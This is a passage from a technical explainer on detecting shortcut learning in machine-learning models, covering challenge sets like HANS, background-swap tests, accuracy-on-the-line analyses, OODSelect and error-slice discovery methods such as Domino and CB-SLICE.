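Mistakes in the feature labels make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose there are two hair colours and the small classifier mislabels 10 per cent of the photographs at random. On the balanced test, the measured gap falls from 35 to 28 points. On the test where 95 per cent of photographs agree, it falls to 11 points, because about two-thirds of the photographs marked as conflicting really agree. Checking the photographs in that group by hand takes little effort and removes most of the error.

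Long lists also produce false alarms. If a tester tries 20 features and none of them matters, on average one of the 20 gaps will still have a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero. Testing again on a fresh sample is a good way to check any feature that stands out.

### How accuracy falls as the shift grows

Hu and colleagues tested several networks on four levels of marginal shift and six levels of conditional shift. Accuracy fell almost linearly as the marginal shift grew. Under conditional shift, accuracy changed little at first and then dropped sharply near the extreme.

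You would expect a straight line from testing one fixed model, because replacing familiar hair colours with unfamiliar ones only changes the weights in an average. The same is true of conditional shift, since the formula above is also a straight line in a. A fixed model should lose accuracy steadily as conflicting cases replace agreeing ones, so the late drop suggests that the model was changing too.

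Hu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the networks at each level, but retraining would explain the bend. While the training data contain a fair number of exceptions, a network has to learn something about faces to classify them. Once the exceptions nearly disappear, it can classify almost all the training images by hair colour alone.

The curve's meaning depends on whether the developer tests a fixed model or retrains the model at every level. For a fixed model, the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting cases determine the whole line, so a bend means that something besides the suspected feature has changed. Retraining at every level takes much more compute, but it shows how strong a correlation the training data can contain before the model fails.

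A marginal test should cover several new values of the feature, because accuracy can fall much more on some values than on others. In the one-colour digit experiment, where colour carried no information about the label, Hu and colleagues tested each network on three new colours. A ResNet18 trained on the full set of blue digits scored 87.54 per cent on green digits but 22.19 per cent on red ones, so testing only on green would have underestimated the problem.

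Hu and colleagues also conclude that larger networks depend on colour more. Averaging their results over all 12 pairs of training colour and new colour shows that the difference depends on the amount of training data:

| Network | Trained on 1,000 digits | Trained on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 21% | 60% |
| Two-layer network | 70% | 68% |

More data greatly helped the larger network but did not help the smaller one. With the full set, the two networks differed by only 8 points.

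### A challenge set for textual inference

Ordinary data often contain few cases in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. A *challenge set* is built to include such cases. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one called HANS for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is.

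"Right for the Wrong Reasons" examines three rules about shared words that models were suspected of relying on. It counts how often each rule was right and wrong in the training data of MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs.

| Rule: answer "entailed" if the hypothesis is... | A pair that breaks the rule | MNLI pairs supporting / contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
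| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Even these few exceptions may not keep a model from learning the rules. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about the word "not".

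For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The rules are nested, since every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence has complete lexical overlap with the sentence it comes from. They therefore kept narrower cases out of the broader categories, so that a failure on subsequences would not be counted as a failure on lexical overlap. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in either order, so that a model could not pass by judging plausibility. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test requires, so that a model would not fail because it had never learned a verb.

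Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, all scored well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was "entailed", but when it was not, their accuracy was below 10 per cent in most categories. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the result is similar to the one for reversed hair colours in CelebA.

The difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the HANS sentences to online workers, who averaged 76 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a similar group on MNLI. HANS is therefore harder, but the workers scored about the same on entailed pairs (75 per cent) as on the others (77 per cent).

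BERT's accuracy varied within each category, which shows that it was not following one simple rule. It was right on 39 per cent of misleading pairs that involved a conjunction, such as "the actor and the doctor", and on none of those that swapped subject and object. Results also vary between training runs, so one run is not enough to judge a training method. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT models trained in the same way from three random starting points averaged 9.5 per cent accuracy on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

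Later language models differ widely on HANS. In the table, the figures for BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4 are averages over the three rules.

| Model | How it was used | Accuracy when overlap gives the right answer | Accuracy when overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 99.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Prompted with three examples | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted without examples | 96.4% | 84.5% |
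| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI | 99.2% | 45.1% |

The Llama 2 and GPT-4 results come from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), and the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 results come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both fine-tuned models scored at least 92 per cent on MNLI, so fine-tuning on ordinary inference data can still leave a much newer model with this shortcut.

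Results also depend on the prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat 70B was right on 43 per cent of the misleading pairs without examples, but on only 3 per cent with three examples from MNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect for Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. The results probably differ because *Lost in Inference* tested models without chat training and took its examples from HANS itself, while MNLI examples rarely contradict the overlap rules.

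Interpreting any of these scores requires looking at accuracy separately for each correct answer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an overall HANS accuracy of 52.3 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 1B. A model could get about that score either by guessing or by answering "entailed" every time.

HANS scores for the newest large models are scarce. Madaan and colleagues point out that developers had largely stopped including inference tests in their model releases by 2024. GPT-4 did fairly well on HANS, so the strongest models of 2026 probably do better, but a good HANS score is weak evidence about whether a model relies on other shortcuts.

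Newer tests still find weaknesses in large models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences at six levels of complexity. Without extended reasoning, the models became less accurate as complexity rose. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted every noun from MNLI's sentences. GPT-4o kept 56 per cent of its above-chance accuracy and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 per cent. The remaining words carry some real evidence, so shortcuts don't account for all of the accuracy the models kept, but a model that needed the full meaning of both sentences would have lost more.

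### Swapping the background of a photograph

A tester can cut an object out of an image and paste it onto a different background. But this also leaves rough edges and odd lighting, which can lower accuracy even if the model doesn't use the background.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with this by making two kinds of swap. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and separately onto a background from a randomly chosen class. Both versions contain pasting errors, so the difference between them is a better measure of how much the background's class matters. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the results were:

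| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Pasted onto a background of the same class | 82.3% |
| Pasted onto a background of a random class | 76.3% |

Comparing the random backgrounds with the originals would have suggested a background effect of about 20 points. The same-class control reduces it to 6.

The gap between the two swaps was 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points across five networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained the difference and found no evidence for either.

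Individual cases can be much worse than an average gap suggests. For 87.5 per cent of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This figure measures vulnerability to backgrounds chosen to cause errors, and ordinary photographs would cause far fewer.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) turned the background swap into a test with many degrees of shift. They combined 1,137 backgrounds with objects from 918 ImageNet classes, and ranked the pairings by how much each object's class differed from the class of the object it replaced. They measured this difference by comparing the weights that ten trained networks use to recognise each class. Two classes count as similar if the networks use similar features to recognise them.

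Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar backgrounds. The models included recent designs and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position, for the particular objects and backgrounds, and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around the pasted object. They could not fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance, such as lighting that looks wrong for the scene. The steady decline disappeared when they ranked the classes by the similarity of their names or by their place in a dictionary of concepts, so the shape of the curve also depends on the measure of distance.

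A complementary test replaces the object and keeps the rest of the scene. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) applied this test to six models that answer questions about images. When asked whether the original object was present, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes in 63 per cent of cases, Gemma-3-12B in 50 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 35 per cent. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B did best, at 27 per cent, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. These are all open models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

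### Where a list of suspects fails

Suspected features often vary together. If most blond people in a test also wear lipstick, shifting hair colour will also shift lipstick, and either could cause the drop in accuracy. Splitting the test by both features helps tell them apart. If accuracy is 95 per cent when only hair colour conflicts with its usual gender and 65 per cent when only lipstick does, lipstick is more likely to be the shortcut.

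This requires photographs of every combination, and some may be too rare to collect. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to produce 3,168 pictures for each pairing of dog breed and background that they needed. They also built tests in which groups of breeds go with groups of backgrounds. In the hardest one, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow during training, and labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. The test images swap the two groups' backgrounds, and a ResNet18 with plain training scored 47 per cent on them. A beach in the training set narrows the choice to two breeds, so a tester who looked only for backgrounds that went with a single breed would miss the correlation.

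A more serious problem is that the list may omit the feature responsible. Researchers have often used CelebA to study models that predict hair colour, with gender as the known irrelevant feature. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined which pictures most strongly activated a network's internal features on this task. Some of the features responded to faces instead of hair, and the pictures that activated them most were largely of people of one race. A model could therefore learn to associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair. A test that shifted only gender might never reveal this failure.

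There are also many possible suspects. Moayeri and colleagues found 630 pairings of an ImageNet class with an irrelevant cue, spread over 357 classes. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on pictures where the cues were weakest. For some classes, however, accuracy was higher on these pictures, because the cue was more strongly associated with a different class. A tester who looks only for drops in accuracy when a cue is missing would overlook these cases.

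Hu and colleagues adapted this test to data without feature labels. They passed coloured digits through a network trained on ImageNet and used its internal features to sort the images of each digit into eight clusters. They then combined the largest cluster from every digit into one dataset, the second largest into another, and so on. They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on the other seven.

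A ResNet18 trained on the first dataset scored 96.06 per cent on held-out digits from that dataset and an average of 94.37 per cent on the others. When trained on the third, it scored 97.75 and 43.19 per cent. The second gap is a clear warning that the third dataset lacks something the network needs, but someone still has to look at the images to find the cause. Hu and colleagues matched the clusters by size, so the third-largest cluster of 3s and the third-largest cluster of 7s need not share a colour or any other property. The clusters may also differ in digit shape, which is relevant to the task, and the smaller ones provide less training data.

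## Finding groups of errors when there is no list of suspects

Average accuracy on a shifted test can hide a shortcut if few of the test cases conflict with it. As in the earlier hair-colour example, a model can have higher overall accuracy than another and still do much worse on those cases. Splitting the test by the feature would reveal this, but only a developer who already suspects the feature can do that. Several methods look for such groups of cases without needing the feature to be named first.

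### Accuracy on the line

For some years, researchers had reason to think that such groups were uncommon. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on an ordinary test and a shifted test. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, so a step from 98 to 99 per cent is longer than a step from 50 to 51.

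The points often fell almost exactly on a rising straight line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. For 162 models that classify satellite images, it accounted for 98.4 per cent of the variation in accuracy on images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

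A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern. If a background goes with one class in training and another in the shifted test, a model that relies on it more will have higher ordinary accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. Many researchers therefore took the positive correlation between the two accuracies as evidence that such shortcuts are rare in real data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) quotes a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and disputes the inference.

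The line only compares models with each other, which weakens the inference. If every model depends on the same shortcut to the same degree, they all lose accuracy on the shifted test, and the line still rises.

The line also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a large one in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with about 95 per cent ordinary accuracy scored from 50 to 95 per cent on images from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues tested a wider range of models on this dataset. They took networks already trained on the tissue images, retrained only the last layer, and in some runs added a penalty that pushed 24 copies to rely on different internal features. Past a certain point, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. They also found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets,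 without using the penalty.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed these patterns because of the models they chose. When they kept only models retrained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and plotted all the networks together, the falling pattern disappeared from their own results. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can also be enough to produce a falling line.

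### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Teney and colleagues exposed the hidden trade-off by varying the models. Another way is to vary the test images. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, turned the search for such images into a general method, OODSelect:

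1. Train many different models on the ordinary training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on a held-out ordinary test.
3. Run every model on every image in the shifted test and record the results in a matrix Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i is right on image j and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy.
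5. Measure the correlation on those images again, using models that played no part in the search.

Here is an invented matrix for three models and six images.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Image 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six | Images 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

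Without the probit transformation, the correlation between the models' accuracy on these images and their ordinary accuracy is +1 for all six images taken together, but −1 for images 5 and 6 alone. Difficulty alone would not identify these two. Images 3 and 6 are equally difficult, with only one model in three right on each, but the best model solves image 3 and the worst model solves image 6.

With tens of thousands of images, nobody can try every subset. Salaudeen and colleagues instead give each image a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

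corr(a, b(s)) + λ (S − Σ_j s_j)²

Here a is the vector of the models' ordinary accuracies, and b(s) is the vector of their weighted accuracies on the shifted images, both on the probit scale. Before the probit transform, model i's weighted accuracy is Σ_j s_j Z_ij / Σ_j s_j. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. In practice most weights end up near 0 or 1. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, and a subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

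In their largest result, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full test but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total. In their detailed results, they report −0.46 for the same subset size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the sign is more certain than the strength. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do better on the full test but worse on this subset, so they must have done much better on the remaining quarter of the images.

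The table uses the detailed results and shows, for each test, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so limits the influence of a few unusual ones.

| Shifted test | Images | Share in subset | Correlation, all images | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
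| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their findings stay the same when they use rank correlation. That conclusion is fair for the X-rays and the comments. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the original negative correlation was probably due to a few models.

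### Is the subset an artefact of the search?

A search through so many subsets can find a negative correlation by chance. With three models and six images, it would often find one even if the matrix were random. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random. They searched with 60 per cent of them, chose settings with another 20 per cent, and reported the correlation on the last 20 per cent. A pattern that existed only by chance in the first group should disappear in the last. In a stricter version, they searched with some families of network and tested on others. The correlation on X-rays became weaker but was still negative.

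They also compared their subsets with two simpler kinds of the same size. Random subsets behaved like the full test, as expected, with a correlation of 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays. The images that the most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, but the results were less consistent than the summary suggests. For 7,500 X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect. For 5,000 tissue images from hospital 5, it was −0.44 for the hardest images and −0.43 for the OODSelect images, so OODSelect did no better there than choosing images by difficulty alone.

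These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result, but they do not show that a shortcut caused it. Wrong labels can produce the same result. If a healthy chest is labelled abnormal, a better model is more likely to classify it as healthy, and the test counts that as an error. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that learns the training hospitals' rules more closely could score lower under another hospital's. Relabelling a sample of the selected images would help distinguish between these explanations.

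The subsets are also hard to interpret. In the X-ray subset, 68 per cent of images were labelled "Pleural Other", which covers less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61 per cent of the full test, a difference small enough to be no more than a clue. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that people may not be able to see some of the features responsible.

OODSelect also needs many models, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset in the experiments. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets so others need not repeat the search, but a subset may not suit a model with different training. When they ran general vision-language models on the image subsets without further training, the correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. OODSelect is therefore most useful for checking a benchmark. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude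 cautiously that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of example.

### Clustering the errors of a single model

A developer usually has one model to debug and cannot train thousands. *Slice discovery* looks for error slices, which are groups of inputs that share some property and on which that model errs unusually often. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines the task as finding, for a fixed model and a set of labelled examples, groups that are coherent enough for a person to interpret and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a margin ε. The model must not have trained on these examples, because a deep network often makes almost no errors on its training data.

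Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed one of the best-known methods. Domino first uses CLIP or a similar network to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster S_j has a typical region of embeddings, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. For embeddings z_i, labels y_i and predictions ŷ_i, Domino maximises

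Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(z_i | S_j) [P(y_i | S_j) P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on how similar the inputs are. Raising γ favours clusters whose members have the same correct label and the same prediction, such as healthy patients whom the model classifies as ill. If γ is too high, the members of a cluster share the same kind of error but have little else in common. Domino can also generate a phrase describing each cluster.

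To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices in real datasets and checked whether Domino found them. Their 1,235 test cases covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, with three kinds of slice:

- A *rare slice* has few training examples.
- A *correlation slice* contains cases that break a link between a feature and the label. This is the kind that a shortcut causes.
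- A *noisy-label slice* has many wrong labels in training.

Domino found the planted slice in 36 per cent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This figure understates its usefulness a little, because a trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and finding one of those counts as a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also tested simulated models whose other errors were random.

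In their results, embeddings from CLIP or another large image network were generally much better than the tested model's own internal features, but CLIP's advantage was far smaller for correlation slices. A model that relies on a feature has to represent it somewhere, so its internal features are a reasonable place to look for shortcuts.

On correlation slices in photographs, however, a very simple method beat Domino's mixture model. It sorts the examples by correct label and predicted label and treats each combination as a slice. This probably works because a strong shortcut makes one feature common to most errors of a given kind. If a network classifies birds by their background, most of the land birds it labels as water birds will have water behind them. This sorting is worth trying first when looking for a shortcut, since it takes one line of code.

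### Grouping errors by concept

A cluster in an embedding still needs an explanation, and the embedding may come from a network that represents the images differently from the tested model. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "blonde hair" or "lake background", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds slices in three steps.

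First, it looks for the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers. Let ĉ_i be the predicted probability that concept i is present, and ŷ the predicted probabilities of the labels. The score for concept i on one example is

T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ with concept i set to 0, ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ with concept i set to 1, ŷ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. CB-SLICE averages the score over the misclassified examples of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. Second, it clusters the misclassified examples by their predictions for these concepts, with extra terms in the objective that favour groups with the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Third, it changes each concept in turn and lists those that most affect which cluster an example belongs to.

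Konforti and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each with two known error slices. They counted how many of the ten examples that most clearly belong to a discovered slice came from the planted group, and did the same for the whole slice. The table gives results for one type of concept bottleneck model.

| Dataset | Domino: top ten | Domino: whole slice | CB-SLICE: top ten | CB-SLICE: whole slice |
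|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird and background) | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA (gender and hair or makeup) | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (sums of two digits) | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

Domino's slices are much less pure than their top ten examples suggest, so a developer who looks only at those examples may misjudge the rest of the slice. However, comparing whole slices gives CB-SLICE an advantage, because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, while Domino also clusters correct answers.

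The concepts can also correct a seemingly obvious explanation. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, so land birds on water are a standard example of a group that models misclassify because of a shortcut. Yet the model classified about 80 per cent of them correctly. CB-SLICE found a slice of land birds that the model wrongly labelled as medium-sized. In this dataset, about 94 per cent of medium-sized birds are water birds, as are nearly all medium-sized birds in front of a lake. The errors came from the combination of size and background, which a test that varied only the background could have missed.

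The main weakness of CB-SLICE is that it needs a list of concepts, so it still partly depends on someone listing the suspects. In all four tests, the irrelevant feature was on the list. If nobody had included the background, CB-SLICE could not have identified it. The method also explains only the concept bottleneck model. A developer who trains one to investigate a different network has to check that both make the same errors.

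### Chest X-rays and the limits of planted slices

Medical images often come with reports and technical records, which could make hidden groups easier to find. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use these reports and records. They trained small networks on chest X-rays and planted one of each of Eyuboglu and colleagues' three kinds of slice. To create the shortcut, they made medical devices such as tubes more common in patients without a collapsed lung, with a correlation of 0.7. They repeated each experiment 100 times with 1,000 training images and 300 test images.

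The baseline uses no clustering and is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property. The other figures are the share of the top ten images in the best slice that had it.

| Information used | Shortcut | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, no clustering | 47% | 30% | 67% |
| Image only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and technical record | 64% | 76% | 69% |
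| Technical record only | 54% | 91% | 36% |

Clustering helped a great deal with the rare slice, which consisted of X-rays taken from the side. The technical record includes the direction of the view, which explains the score of 91 per cent. For the shortcut, clustering improved on the plain list of errors by only 7 to 17 points. Even these gains are optimistic, because Liu and colleagues kept up to five slices per run and reported the one that best matched the planted group, which a developer who doesn't already know the group can't do.

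In a preliminary run with noisy labels, clustering only the misclassified images of each class more than doubled precision for most types of input. This is consistent with the choice made in CB-SLICE, but a single run is weak evidence.

Planted slices may also be easier to find than real ones. *GH-ESD* (2025) makes this criticism of tests built on artificial correlations, and offers a collection of naturally occurring error slices in which experts marked where object detectors failed. In real data, a method can also find the wrong correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used a clustering method called SpRAy to divide the images in a dataset called Follicles into groups, then used accuracy on those groups to choose among repaired models. This worked about as well as picking a model at random, whereas using the true groups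 had led to a useful choice. SpRAy may have found a different correlation from the intended one, but nobody could check without labels for that other correlation.

### Whether slices help people find the fault

A slice is useful only if someone can work out from it where the model fails. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. The study used errors the network already made rather than planting any. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis for each group, such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors.

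Johnson and colleagues then collected new photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
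| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

The only statistically significant difference was Domino's advantage over random errors. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the resulting hypotheses were wrong, and a team that acted on one of them would collect data or change the model for no benefit.

Coherent slices were no more likely than others to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of all giraffes, and also 20 per cent of giraffes standing in shade. A method that groups the missed giraffes in shade will produce a very coherent slice, and the developer will conclude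 that shade is the problem, even though the model misses giraffes just as often elsewhere.

People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25 per cent of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three disagreed on 30 per cent. Experts in a particular field might agree more often, but the study did not test this.

There is little newer evidence from people. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four practitioners preferred its slices to those of an earlier version, but it did not check whether the practitioners' explanations were right.

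The remedy is to test each hypothesis on the complete group, including the cases the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers SemSlicer, a tool that aims to find every example that fits a given description. A random sample of the group also works if it is large enough. Johnson and colleagues accepted as few as 15 photographs per hypothesis. At 50 per cent accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 13 points, so some of their verdicts were probably wrong. With 100 photographs, the standard error falls to 5 points, small enough to detect a 20-point gap reliably.

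## Naming what a group of errors has in common

The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues had to work out by eye what the images in each group shared. A developer can make this easier by comparing written descriptions of failures and successes, by mapping which parts of an input affected the model's output, or by searching a network's internal features for ones that tend to occur with errors.

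### Comparing failures and successes in words

A 2024 method called bias-to-text turns the problem into one about words:

1. Take images with the same correct label, and separate those the model got wrong from those it got right.
2. Have a captioning network describe each image.
3. List the words that occur often in the captions of the failures.
4. Use CLIP to measure how closely each word matches the images themselves, and keep the words that match the failures better than the successes.

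Suppose a bird classifier gets 100 of 1,000 land birds wrong. The counts below are invented.

| Word | In captions of the 100 failures | In captions of the 900 successes | Error rate with the word | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| branch | 30 | 270 | 10% | 10% |
| water | 60 | 90 | 40% | 5% |

"Branch" is as common among the successes as among the failures, so it doesn't explain the failures. The same comparison would prevent the mistake about giraffes in the shade, because "shade" would appear equally often in captions of the giraffes that the model detected. Keeping the label fixed also matters, because otherwise the list fills up with words for whichever class is hardest.

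Captions leave out most of what is in an image. A captioning network rarely mentions a slight blur or a grey border, so this approach works best when the errors share an object or a setting.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the ability to query a model, not its training images or internals. A language model writes a prompt such as "a picture of a bird", an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the class under study. The language model then revises the prompt to raise that probability. Whenever the probability is high, another network lists five details of the picture, and the details that recur most often become the description. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, the method produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, which fits the known shortcut. Each class can take up to 1,000 rounds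 of about 15 seconds, or roughly four hours on two high-end processors.

UNBOX looks for features that accompany a high predicted probability and does not compare failures with successes. A word may therefore be frequent only because of what the generator tends to produce. If the generator usually shows land birds on branches, "branch" will be frequent even when the classifier does not use branches.

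### Mapping which parts of an image moved the output

An *attribution map* gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the model's output. One method, Expected Gradients, defines the score of pixel i in image x as

φ_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x'_i) · ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i ]

Here x' is a randomly chosen reference image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The derivative, taken at a point between x' and x, measures how sensitive the output f is to the pixel. For a model that computes 3x_1 and ignores x_2, the first pixel scores three times its difference from the average reference value, and the second scores zero. A pixel scores highly if the model is sensitive to it and its value is unusual.

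A map shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If it highlights a bird's wing, the model could be relying on the wing's colour, texture or shape. Maps also work poorly for properties that have no location, such as a picture's overall brightness.

Reading thousands of attribution maps one by one is slow, so SpRAy shrinks and clusters them, and a person then inspects each cluster. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison between three networks: the one under investigation, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected irrelevant feature. The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by each network's attribution scores. It then tests whether the investigated network's ranking resembles the feature predictor's after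 removing what the balanced network's ranking can explain. Finally, it groups images with similar patterns.

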